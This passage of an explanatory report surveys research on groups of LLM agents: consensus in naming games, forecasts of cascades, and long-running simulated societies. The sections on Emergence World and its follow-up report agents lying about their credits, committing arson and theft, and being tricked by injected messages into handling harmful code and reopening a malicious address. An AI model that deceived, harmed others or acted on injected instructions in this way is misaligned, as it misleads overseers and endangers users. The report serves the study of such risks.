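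Large groups didn't always reach a consensus. For the words "less" and "more", both unanimous states were unstable with Llama agents, and large groups went on using both words. When larger groups did reach a consensus, they were more predictable.

Larger groups found it harder to agree in the experiment with letters because each agent receives a longer list as the group grows, and most models then follow the majority less closely. In the naming game, by contrast, an agent remembers five meetings whether the population has ten members or a million, so its behaviour stays the same and only the effect of chance gets smaller. Anyone who adds agents to a working system therefore has to ask whether each agent will have more to read, as it probably will if the agents share one message board.

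Flint and colleagues also let agents add short explanations of their choices, which other agents then kept in memory. Groups still developed biases that grew with group size. They haven't yet established whether reversals happen in this version.

### Temperature and the time to agree

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied how long agreement takes when the models' choices become more random. It used an older form of the naming game with 10,000 possible words, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and the listener, a small language model, answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If it is no, the listener adds the word to its list unless it is already there.

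Two numbers describe a listener: *π*, the chance that it says yes to a word already on its list, and *φ*, the chance that it says yes to a new one. A mean-field calculation for the stage when two words remain predicts that the population will move towards agreement if

3*π* − 2*φ* − 1 > 0.

A listener that never accepts a new word needs to recognise a familiar one more than a third of the time.

In groups of 150 agents, raising the temperature affected the three models differently. Llama 3.1 8B accepted new words more often, which slowed agreement. Mistral 7B hardly changed. Phi-3 14B agreed faster at high temperatures. At the lowest temperature, its lists grew to about 34 entries per agent and the group failed to agree within 175,000 steps. At the highest, Phi-3's measured rates fell slightly short of the condition above (*π* ≈ 0.30, *φ* ≈ 0.04), but its groups still reached consensus, so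 the formula is only a rough guide for groups of this size.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. The question was whether to add the proposed word to the list, and a listener that already has the word could sensibly answer no. The software would count that as a failure to agree. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates but didn't test any.

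In the standard game without language models, the number of meetings needed grows in proportion to *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, so a group three times as large needs about five times as many. With language models, the exponent changed with temperature, and for the noisiest model it rose above 3/2. These estimates come from groups of 50 to 150, too narrow a range to predict how long 10,000 agents would take. Temperature may matter less in other tasks, since it made little difference to the response curves in the letter experiment or to the size effects that Flint and colleagues found.

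### Goals, incentives and consequences

Agents in real systems usually have work to do. In the letter experiment, they had no goal or reward, and their choice had no consequences. In the naming game, agents earn points, but only for matching one partner, and either word is as good as the other. Neither experiment tests whether agents can divide up a job or whether a group would give up a popular plan that was failing.

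*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related experiment in which the questions did have correct answers. Models compared the lengths of lines and made no mistakes alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that other participants had done so. They conformed more when they were told the others were scientists or judges than when they were told the others were children or chatbots. Models can therefore follow the majority even when a question has a correct answer, although agents in a working system might be able to check the answer themselves.

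Giordano De Marzo's experiments did not test whether goals or rewards make coordination easier, but he told Dolan that he would expect them to. That seems plausible when all the agents want the same thing, but many agents will want different things. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) considers agents that compete for limited resources such as charging slots, bandwidth and priority in traffic. When there are few charging slots, agents that all follow the majority end up in the same queue.

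## Can tests of a single agent predict a whole network?

Tests of a single agent can predict what a whole network does if the tests cover everything the agent responds to. Researchers have shown this for very simple agents that make one yes-or-no decision. Forecasts are less accurate for agents that exchange arguments, and the number of tests needed rises steeply as agents become more realistic.

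The mean-field calculations in the previous section worked for groups in which every agent faces the same situation. In a network, one agent may have three contacts and another a hundred. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) investigates what a test has to measure in that case by studying cascades, in which a post spreads because agents share what their contacts have shared.

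### Measuring how one agent responds

The agents run on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompt tells the model that it is a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, shows it a post, and states that *m* of the *k* peers it follows support the post. The model then decides whether to share the post, answering yes or no. It has no memory of earlier decisions.

Baumann and Starnini call the probability of a yes *f*(*m*, *k*). To measure it, they asked the same question 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. They did this for four political posts and 147 values of *k* up to 155, including every number of contacts that occurred in their networks.

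During a cascade, an agent that declines gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

For example, if the probabilities at one, two and three sharing contacts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the agent declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the cumulative response *F* is 0.64.

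### From one agent to a cascade

Suppose that a share *s* of the agents, chosen at random, start by sharing the post. To work out how far it spreads, Baumann and Starnini used a theory of cascades that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Its central quantity is *q*, the probability that someone who follows a random link in the network finds an agent that shares the post:

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *A*(*k*, *q*)

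In words, the agent at the end of the link either shared the post from the start or was persuaded later by its other contacts. The weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability that this agent has *k* contacts. Well-connected agents count for more here, because an agent with ten contacts is at the end of ten times as many links as an agent with one. *A*(*k*, *q*) is the probability that the agent's other *k* − 1 contacts persuade it:

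*A*(*k*, *q*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *B*(*m*; *k* − 1, *q*) *F*(*m*, *k*)

where *B* is the binomial probability that exactly *m* of those *k* − 1 contacts share the post when each does so with probability *q*.

The unknown *q* appears on both sides because an agent's behaviour depends on that of its contacts, whose behaviour depends on their own contacts. A value of *q* that solves the equation is called a fixed point. Starting from *q* = 0 and applying the formula repeatedly raises *q* until it reaches the smallest fixed point, where the cascade stops. A similar sum over all *k* contacts then gives the final fraction of agents that have shared the post.

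For example, this produces a tipping point when every agent has four contacts and shares the post as soon as two of them have. *A* is then the probability that at least two of the other three contacts share, which is *q*²(3 − 2*q*), the same formula as for the majority rule earlier in this report. The post eventually reaches 22% of agents if 10% start with it, and 30% if 11% do. If 12% start with it, it reaches everyone, because the smaller fixed point disappears when *s* passes 1/9.

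### The forecast against 1,000 agents

Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with full simulations, in which the language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. They used three types of network. Two were random, one with an average of 2 contacts per agent and the other with 5. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, favouring those that already had many links, so most agents had 3 to 5 contacts and a few hubs had more than 100. The table gives the share of starting agents at which the theory predicts that a post will reach at least half the network.

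| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The simulations came close to these predictions. In the denser random network, the tipping points of the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, compared with a predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. In the network with hubs, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, a little above the predicted 4.4% to 13.3%. The theory describes an infinitely large network, and the jump is less sharp with only 1,000 agents.

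The gun post behaved differently in the sparsest network because agents with few contacts shared it much more readily than the other posts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. Agents with many contacts shared all four posts at about the same rate.

### What happens when the test ignores the number of contacts

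Unlike the people in many theories of contagion, these agents did not respond to the fraction of their contacts who had shared a post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.01 at most. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

The number of contacts who had to share before an agent became more likely than not to share also varied with how many contacts the agent had. Agents with 20 contacts needed about six (about 30%), while agents with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18 (8% to 12%).

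To see how much the number of contacts matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all the numbers of contacts in a network and gave every agent that same response. In the network with hubs, the forecast of a post's final reach was then wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points, averaged over starting shares from 0.5% to 30% of the agents. The predicted starting share needed for a post to take off was 1% or less with the averaged response and 4% to 13% with the full response.

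Part of this large error arises because the average gave every number of contacts the same weight, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts contributed 94% of the average. When Baumann and Starnini instead weighted each response by how often a cascade would reach an agent with that many contacts, the mean error over all posts and networks fell from 14.0 to 7.6 points. In the network with hubs, the error was still 4 to 15 points.

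A response measured in one large group gave even worse predictions in most cases. Baumann and Starnini took the response of agents with 155 contacts and applied it to every agent. Every post spread widely from 0.5% of the agents when they matched agents by the fraction of their contacts who had shared it, but posts hardly spread when they matched by the number. A majority force measured in a single group of 50 may therefore poorly predict the behavior of a network where most agents hear from five others.

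### Why the errors grow near the tipping point

A small error in one agent's response spreads through the network in the same way as the post. If the test slightly overstates how willing agents are to share, the theory predicts a few extra sharers, who persuade a few more, and so on. If each extra sharer leads to *g* others, the total effect is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

times the original error. In the example with four contacts, this factor is 4 when 10% of agents start with the post and about 14 when 11% do. At the tipping point, *g* reaches 1 and the factor has no limit. Whether a post will take off is therefore the forecast most sensitive to mistakes in the test.

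Older simulations without language models also showed a narrow transition. In *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), about 215 starting nodes in a network of 4,500 set off a network-wide cascade perhaps 20% of the time. The range between too few starting nodes and enough was typically no wider than about 10% of the number of starting nodes, or about 20 nodes here.

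Baumann and Starnini showed that correcting the averaged forecast with a factor calculated from the network can't replace the detailed measurements, because the error also depends on which situations the cascade passes through. Two posts can depend equally strongly on the number of contacts, but one may do so mainly among agents that the cascade reaches and the other mainly among agents that it misses. On the same network, the ratio of the error to the strength of this dependence differed between posts by a factor of about two.

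The direction of the error can also change. Averaging usually made posts seem more contagious than they were, but in the sparsest network it made the gun post seem less contagious. The forecast of that post's reach was up to 50 points too low, so a correction that lowered every forecast would have made this one worse.

### Why the success was expected

Baumann and Starnini say they expected the full response to work. Their agents have no memory and make one binary choice, and the test uses the same prompt as the simulation. Once the post, *m* and *k* are known, each decision is like the toss of a weighted coin, and the test measures its weight. Replacing the agents with these coins should give the same cascades, apart from measurement error.

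The comparison still shows that the approximations in the cascade theory are good enough for these networks, and that leaving out a single variable can make the forecast inaccurate. It does not show that agents with more to remember and say are as predictable. It is also hard to explain why the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted from its measured response, and why the simulation in both random networks was closer to the forecast from the averaged response than to the one from the full response. One guess is that small errors in the measured probabilities are the cause.

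The forecasts are also for averages over many runs. Single cascades can be much harder to predict, even when the rules are fully known. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, simulated agents that followed a simple threshold rule and used regression to try to predict the size of each cascade in advance. The regressions explained only 32% of the variance in cascade size in random networks and 46% in networks with hubs.

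In *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025), cascades that began at a single node in a network made up of distinct parts came in two sizes, and the standard large-scale calculation revealed only the larger one. This could matter for AI agents, since companies often divide them into teams with few links to each other.

### Agents with a short memory

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game from the previous section, in which agents remember their last five meetings. It reuses the table of responses recorded for each model, but lets agents meet only their neighbours in a network of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

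For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement everywhere, the same word won most runs in every type of network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two of 1,000 agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs, and it won every run in larger populations. When each agent had only four fixed partners, the agents responded exactly as before, but "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000.

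Agents that keep the same partners share a history, so their memories come to resemble each other, which can change the result. The group equation in the previous section leaves out this resemblance. In one case, Llama agents that never agreed on a word in a fully mixed population did agree in sparse networks, but only if they kept the same partners. A complete table of one agent's responses can still predict the network, but researchers may have to simulate each meeting instead of using an equation for the average. Passaro and colleagues did not repeat the network runs with live models.

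### Agents that exchange arguments

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tried to predict discussions among AI agents. They ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight rounds each, using four models. In some groups, the agents chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem. In the others, they agreed or disagreed with a political statement. In the political discussions each agent had the profile of a different person, and in the mathematical ones each had seen the solution to a different problem. Every agent had friendly and unfriendly contacts, whose messages arrived in separate inboxes.

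The forecasting rule ignores what the messages say. If an opinion is +1 or −1, *S*<sub>+</sub> is the sum of the opinions of an agent's friendly contacts and *S*<sub>−</sub> the sum for its unfriendly ones, the probability that its next opinion is +1 is

*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*h*</sup>), with *h* = *aS*<sub>+</sub> + *bS*<sub>−</sub> + *g*.

Here *g* is the agent's own leaning, which the rule estimates from its profile and the question. The weight *a* was always positive. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, *b* was also positive, so most agents moved slightly towards even their unfriendly contacts.

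El and colleagues fitted these numbers to opinion changes inside groups, so their results show how well a compact rule can forecast a group on questions that weren't used to fit it, but don't strictly test whether isolated agents predict a network. The researchers scored the rule by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't, and to both opinions. Otherwise, a rule that always predicted "no change" would score well, because most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next.

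The rule scored between 75 and 86 for the four models when predicting one round ahead, while guessing would score 50. In a harder test, the rule predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions, using its own earlier predictions as input. The table compares these scores with the best of three simple baselines: assuming that no agent changes its opinion, ignoring all contacts, or using only the group's average opinion.

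| Model | Politics, fitted rule | Politics, best baseline | Mathematics, fitted rule | Mathematics, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3n | 67.8 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70.8 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

The rule was clearly better for GPT-4o mini, but for Gemma and Llama on mathematics it gained less than two points. It also carried over to types of network not used for fitting, with scores for GPT-4o mini of 60 to 89 over the full eight rounds. El and colleagues also fitted the rule to a group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and obtained scores of 70 on politics and 67 on mathematics.

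Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome, such as a clear majority or an even split. They therefore also checked whether the rule predicts how common each kind of outcome is. Its predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. An operator could use such a forecast to predict how often groups will split, but not whether a particular group will.

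### Better forecasts of individuals, worse forecasts of groups

A rule that predicts individual agents more accurately doesn't always predict the group more accurately. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these discussions with several simple rules. Including the opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, but the benefit depended on how much the new setting differed from the old one.

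Past opinions were a less reliable guide. In early tests, adding them had opposite effects on forecasts for two models, but this difference did not reappear with 24 new statements. For Qwen, past opinions helped when the rule was given three real rounds, but a simpler two-state model fitted to those rounds still did better than the network rule with an adjusted starting bias.

Itkin also gives a mathematical limit on the error in a group forecast, which depends on the sum of the errors over all agents and rounds and so weakens as the group grows. Suppose a rule gives every agent in every round a 52% chance of agreeing when the true chance is 50%. If the agents decide independently within each round, the limit guarantees that the forecast share of agreeing agents is within 32 percentage points of the true share for 32 agents and eight rounds, but it guarantees nothing for 10,000 agents. This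 is a worst case, so the actual error could be far smaller, but only a comparison with real group runs can show whether it is.

### Agents that attend to only a few contacts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that an agent may have access to many messages but be influenced by only a few. Their model gives each contact *j* of agent *i* a score *v*<sub>*ij*</sub>, based on how much *i* hears from *j* and how central *j* is in the network. The influence of *j* on *i* is then

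*C*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *v*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>1/*r*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *v*<sub>*ik*</sub><sup>1/*r*</sup>

where *r* is the width of attention. If three contacts have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first has 50% of the influence at *r* = 1. At *r* = 0.1 it has more than 99%, and at *r* = 10 only 35%.

The theory predicts that when attention is narrow enough and everyone's strongest source is the same agent, a group of any size is worth at most eight independent opinions. The group is worth more when attention is wide, but agents with many contacts still have more influence than others. For example, if half of 100 agents have 2 contacts each and the other half have 10, the group is worth about 69 independent opinions.

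Liu and colleagues tested the predicted effect on groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents. They controlled attention by choosing which messages each agent saw, and they placed a confidently wrong agent at the centre. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in HiddenBench, where 24 agents each hold a different clue to a problem, and by 61 points in Werewolf, where 16 agents try to identify a hidden opponent. These large gains depended on the confidently wrong agent, so they don't show how often groups follow a bad leader in ordinary use.

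The third task, AgentsNet, was to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. When the stronger agents were at the centre of the network, groups of 8 had 1.5 fewer conflicts and groups of 50 had 10.6 fewer.

For these tasks, the theory predicts the direction of the change rather than a score. Liu and colleagues made numerical predictions only in a simpler test, where each agent estimated a number and kept giving some weight to its own first estimate. The theory accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates, and when its prediction was 10 higher, the actual estimate was 8.8 higher on average.

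They also proved a limit on how far the agents can stray from the theory. If an agent deviates from the expected update by at most *d* in any round and gives a weight of at most *λ* to other agents, the gap never exceeds

*d*/(1 − *λ*).

With *d* = 3, the limit is 4 when *λ* = 0.25 and 30 when *λ* = 0.9. It held in all 254 cases they examined. But they measured *d* from the record after each run and fitted *λ* to the agents' behaviour, so the limit was not a forecast. When agents give no weight to their first estimate, as in the discussion tasks, *λ* is 1 and there is no limit.

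### How many measurements would realistic agents need?

Baumann and Starnini made about two million queries for each post. An agent with *k* contacts can see *k* different numbers of sharers, so the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. In their two random networks, nobody had more than 18 contacts, so 34,200 queries would have been enough to cover all 171 combinations of contacts and sharers. The few hubs in the third network accounted for nearly all the queries.

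Running the whole network sometimes takes fewer queries than measuring a single agent's response. An agent in the simulation makes at most one decision per contact, so a run with 1,000 agents and about 6 contacts each takes at most about 6,000 decisions. Two million queries would be enough for more than 300 such runs. But researchers can reuse the measured response for other networks, including much larger ones, without querying the model again.

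That advantage shrinks when the response depends on more variables, because each one multiplies the number of combinations. The table starts with agents like those of Baumann and Starnini and adds 100 personas, a memory of five meetings as in the naming game (1,365 possible states), and 20 yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it cites a source.

| What the tests cover | Combinations | Queries at 200 each |
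|---|---|---|
| Up to 155 contacts | 12,090 | 2.4 million |
| And 100 personas | 1.2 million | 240 million |
| And a memory of five meetings | 1.7 billion | 330 billion |
| And 20 features of the message | 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

At a million queries per second, the queries in the last row would take about 11,000 years. Mixing models adds combinations, since an agent's response may also depend on which model its contact runs on. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports influence separately for each pairing of models, including cases where a peer's message backfires. Ten models form 100 such pairings, counting both directions and pairings of a model with itself.

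If similar situations produce similar responses, researchers don't need to fill in the whole table. They could test a sample of situations and fit a rule that predicts the rest, as El and colleagues did with a few weights in place of millions of entries. Whether language models respond this regularly is an open question, and the earlier finding that a small change in wording can alter a committee's decision is a reason to doubt it.

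Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one variable at a time until the forecast matches a full simulation. The last variable added would show how much detail a forecast needs. The method requires running the full simulation, and it works best when the agents keep meeting the same kinds of situation. In an open-ended system, the agents may create situations that were not in any test.

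## What happens when agents run for a long time without a fixed task?

When AI agents run for a long time without a fixed task, their behaviour often follows the same broad pattern from run to run, though the details mostly differ. In repeated runs of one simulated society, for example, agents always narrowed their contacts to a few partners, but not always the same ones. It is much harder to predict how long a population will survive.

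### Why there may be no state to return to

An analyst can tell whether a system has returned to a state *x*\* only if *x*\* and the current state list the same quantities. In an open-ended system, that list can grow. Suppose a system has 10 agents and 200 shared files on Monday, and by Tuesday the agents have written 30 more files and admitted another agent. If the state has one entry for each agent and file, it grows from 210 entries to 241, so the analyst can't subtract one state from the other.

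One remedy is to give every file and agent that could ever exist its own place in the list and leave most places empty. The subtraction then works, but if the agents never delete anything, the number of files only goes up and the population can't return to any earlier state. The analyst also has to know beforehand which places will matter. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, points out that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to name the relevant dimensions in advance, although open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. Its own definition excludes any system that converges to a fixed equilibrium.

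A population's structure can still be stable while its content keeps changing. Structure here means quantities such as the number of files or the number of partners each agent has, and content means the particular files and partners. Suppose the agents write *a* files each round, and a share *d* of the existing files expires. The number of files *N* then follows

*N*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *d*)*N*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*,

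which has a fixed point at *a*/*d*. With 5 new files a round and 2% expiring, the population keeps about 250. If someone adds 100 extra files, half of the excess disappears within 34 rounds. After 350 rounds there are still about 250 files, but probably none of the original ones.

This works only while the rule stays the same. If the agents decide to keep every file forever, *d* falls to 0 and the fixed point disappears. Extinction is the only state sure to remain fixed, at least if nobody outside the system adds new agents.

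### Populations that live, die and leave notes

Extinction was common in TerraLingua. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to stay alive. All of them ran on the same small open model. They could give energy to their neighbours or steal it, send messages, and have offspring that inherited a slightly altered version of their personality. They could also leave artefacts, short texts that other agents could find, read and edit. No agent lived longer than 100 steps, so a run of the maximum 3,000 steps covered at least 30 lifetimes.

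The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. The table gives averages for six of them.

| Version | Steps survived | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, memory of one step | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't see existing artefacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Memory of 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Memory of 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
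| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

All six averages are below 3,000, so at least one population died out in every version. Agents told to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to eat and reproduce, and their populations lasted little longer than one lifetime. The early extinction of populations with plentiful food is more surprising. The researchers think the longer memory overloaded these agents, but they infer this from the survival times. Five runs is also a small sample for an outcome that varied so widely.

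Artefacts allow a dispute to continue after the agents who started it have died. Late in one run, at step 2,603, an agent left a note ordering all agents to report to a particular square. Others responded with declarations of independence, including one titled "freedom manifesto final", and at step 2,790 an agent left a new note again demanding obedience. Every agent alive at the first order must have died by step 2,703, so the agent who wrote the later order was born after the dispute began.

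Most artefacts added little that was new. In the standard version, a language model compared each artefact with all earlier ones and scored only about 0.4% of them above 3 out of 5 for novelty. But agents kept building on earlier artefacts. The longest chain of artefacts, each derived from the one before, averaged 175 links in the standard version and 102 with plentiful food. When agents couldn't see existing artefacts, the chains stayed short, even though those populations survived longest. Long survival and cumulative culture are therefore separate outcomes that need separate forecasts.

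### The same society, ten times over

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) examines which patterns recur when one society of 50 agents is run ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 simulated hours in total. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and they had no goals or assigned partners.

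In all ten runs, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. A pair counted as lasting once the two agents had been in contact for seven consecutive hours. In a typical hour, about 57% of the newer pairs stopped communicating and 4% became lasting. A lasting pair had an 81% chance of continuing for another hour. At that rate, half of these pairs would end within about three and a half hours, but new ones kept forming, and the average number of contacts per agent stayed low and steady.

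Of the 37 quantities the researchers tracked, 32 were stable across the runs. The other five included the agents' tendency to talk to others from the same region.

Some of the same pairs also formed in several runs. Sociable agents would pair up again by chance more often than others, so Alisch and colleagues compared the runs with shuffled networks in which every agent kept its number of lasting partners. Pairs recurred more often in the actual runs than in the shuffled networks. But this held only in the main set-up and not when the researchers changed the personas or the model, so it may not be a general feature of such societies.

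The agents' histories affected their behaviour about as much as their instructions did. When the researchers gave one agent another's accumulated memory, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they swapped the personas. The starting prompts therefore leave out much of what shapes an agent's later behaviour.

### Conversations that stay near their starting point

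The agents in these societies had platforms to use or food to find. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents on the same model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, role, goal or outside information. They did this three times with each of five models, for a total of 15 runs.

They turned the text of every ten rounds into a list of numbers *e*<sub>*t*</sub> that represents its meaning, and measured how far the conversation had moved from its beginning:

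distance = 1 − cos(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Over the last 500 rounds, the distance averaged only 0.19. Separate runs also stayed close to one another. The agents kept using new words even though the meaning hardly changed.

The models' conversations seem to have been narrow almost from the start and to have stayed that way, so "collapse" may be too strong a word. A separate measure of how many different meanings appear within ten rounds fell by only 0.02 between the early and late phases. On the same measure, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.31 higher than conversations between models on matching topics.

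Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways of widening them, including mixing models, adding agents and introducing outside ideas every 30 rounds, but none worked reliably. Raising the temperature of one model, Phi-4, from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but the distance it travelled fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs differ more, but mainly because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

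A single model reading its own output showed a similar pattern, so interaction between agents may not be the cause. This fits Ko and Geiping's finding that each model drifted towards its own characteristic region in short debates.

The first 50 rounds gave some indication of where a conversation would settle, but guessing the average final distance of the 15 runs every time might have been as accurate for anyone who already knew that average. Predictions from the first 50 rounds had an average error of 0.060, while the final distances had a standard deviation of only 0.056.

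### The same town with different models

The most widely reported long runs come from Emergence AI, a New York start-up. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools and could read real news. If 70% of those voting agreed, the agents could change the rules, admit or delete agents, and add tools they had programmed themselves. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

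The researchers set up five such towns. In each of four towns, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture. The table combines the researchers' results with crime figures from Verdict, a business news site. The last column counts lies that the town's records confirmed, such as an agent claiming to have no credits when it had some.

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed lies |
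|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 111 arsons, 507 physical conflicts | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | 12 |

Each row of the table describes a single run, so the table is not a ranking of models. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each condition "several times", without giving the number, and that the broad outcome was the same each time. They chose one representative run to report and explicitly make no statistical claims about which model is better.

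If "several" meant three, a town that collapsed every time might still have only a 37% chance of collapsing in any one run, because 0.37<sup>3</sup> is about 5%. The difference between total survival and total extinction is probably due partly to the model, since that was the only thing the researchers deliberately changed. The exact numbers of crimes or new laws could easily be due to chance in a single run. Survival also depends on more than the model. In TerraLingua, populations using the same model lasted from 108 to 2,251 steps on average, depending on the prompt and on what the agents could see.

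Akkil and colleagues call the outcomes attractors, but they started every town in the same condition, so they didn't test whether other starting points lead to the same outcome.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict reports that the company builds agents and the software that coordinates them for businesses, and that its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue for a separate safety layer based on formal verification. But the company released the prompts and logs of the reported runs, so others can check its counts.

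The agents made less use of their power to change the system than one might expect. Across the five towns, they added 59 articles to their constitutions but created only two new tools, which they used nine times in total. They created no new agents, although those in the mixed town approved one and wrote it a welcome letter.

### Agents among other models

Some agents behaved differently in the mixed town. The table shows the share of their actions that were violent, destructive or thieving.

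| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

According to Akkil and colleagues, an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, although the press coverage emphasised that they had begun to break rules. The change in Grok was much larger, but the Grok town lasted only four days and its agents may have been retaliating against one another, so the two rates come from very different circumstances.

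Agents running on the same model also differed widely. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 offences, while the third committed three. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers think this could reflect growing restraint, but seven of the ten agents died during the run, which alone would have reduced the number of offences.

Some agents behaved differently in mixed company, but this doesn't establish that they became "less predictable", as Nitta told Verdict. To show that, the company would have to run the mixed town many times and find that its outcomes varied more than those of the other towns.

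### Disturbances that come back

In a second study, published in September 2026, Emergence AI deliberately disturbed its towns. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and one used a mix. On day 4 the researchers sent messages meant to trick agents into running harmful code. On day 10 they spread a false report that lawmakers planned to shut the towns down, and on day 13 they gave the agents a tool for reading one another's private diaries.

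Techno-Science's *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein*, which describes the same set-up without naming the study, reports that none of the towns withstood all three. Some agents recognised the trick and warned their neighbours, yet still interacted with the harmful content. In one case, agents stored a malicious address in memory and opened it again about 46 hours later. An operator who checked the town soon after the attack could have concluded that it had recovered, because the disturbance remained in the town's state, in files that the visible behaviour did not reveal.

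The agents in each town also developed their own way of writing. According to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agents became wordy and used a lot of jargon. Neither this report nor the other press accounts say how often the company ran each town, so these styles may not recur in new runs.

One result did resemble the first study's. The Grok town again ended on day 4, this time because its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The agents ran on Grok 4.3 instead of Grok 4.1 Fast, so this wasn't an exact repetition, but the second collapse makes it less likely that the first was an accident.

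### What can be forecast

The best-supported forecasts are about structure in a set-up that researchers have already run many times. In all ten runs of the 50-agent society, contacts narrowed to a few lasting pairs, so an operator who restarted it could expect the same. However, ten out of ten is still compatible with a pattern that appears in only about 74% of runs.

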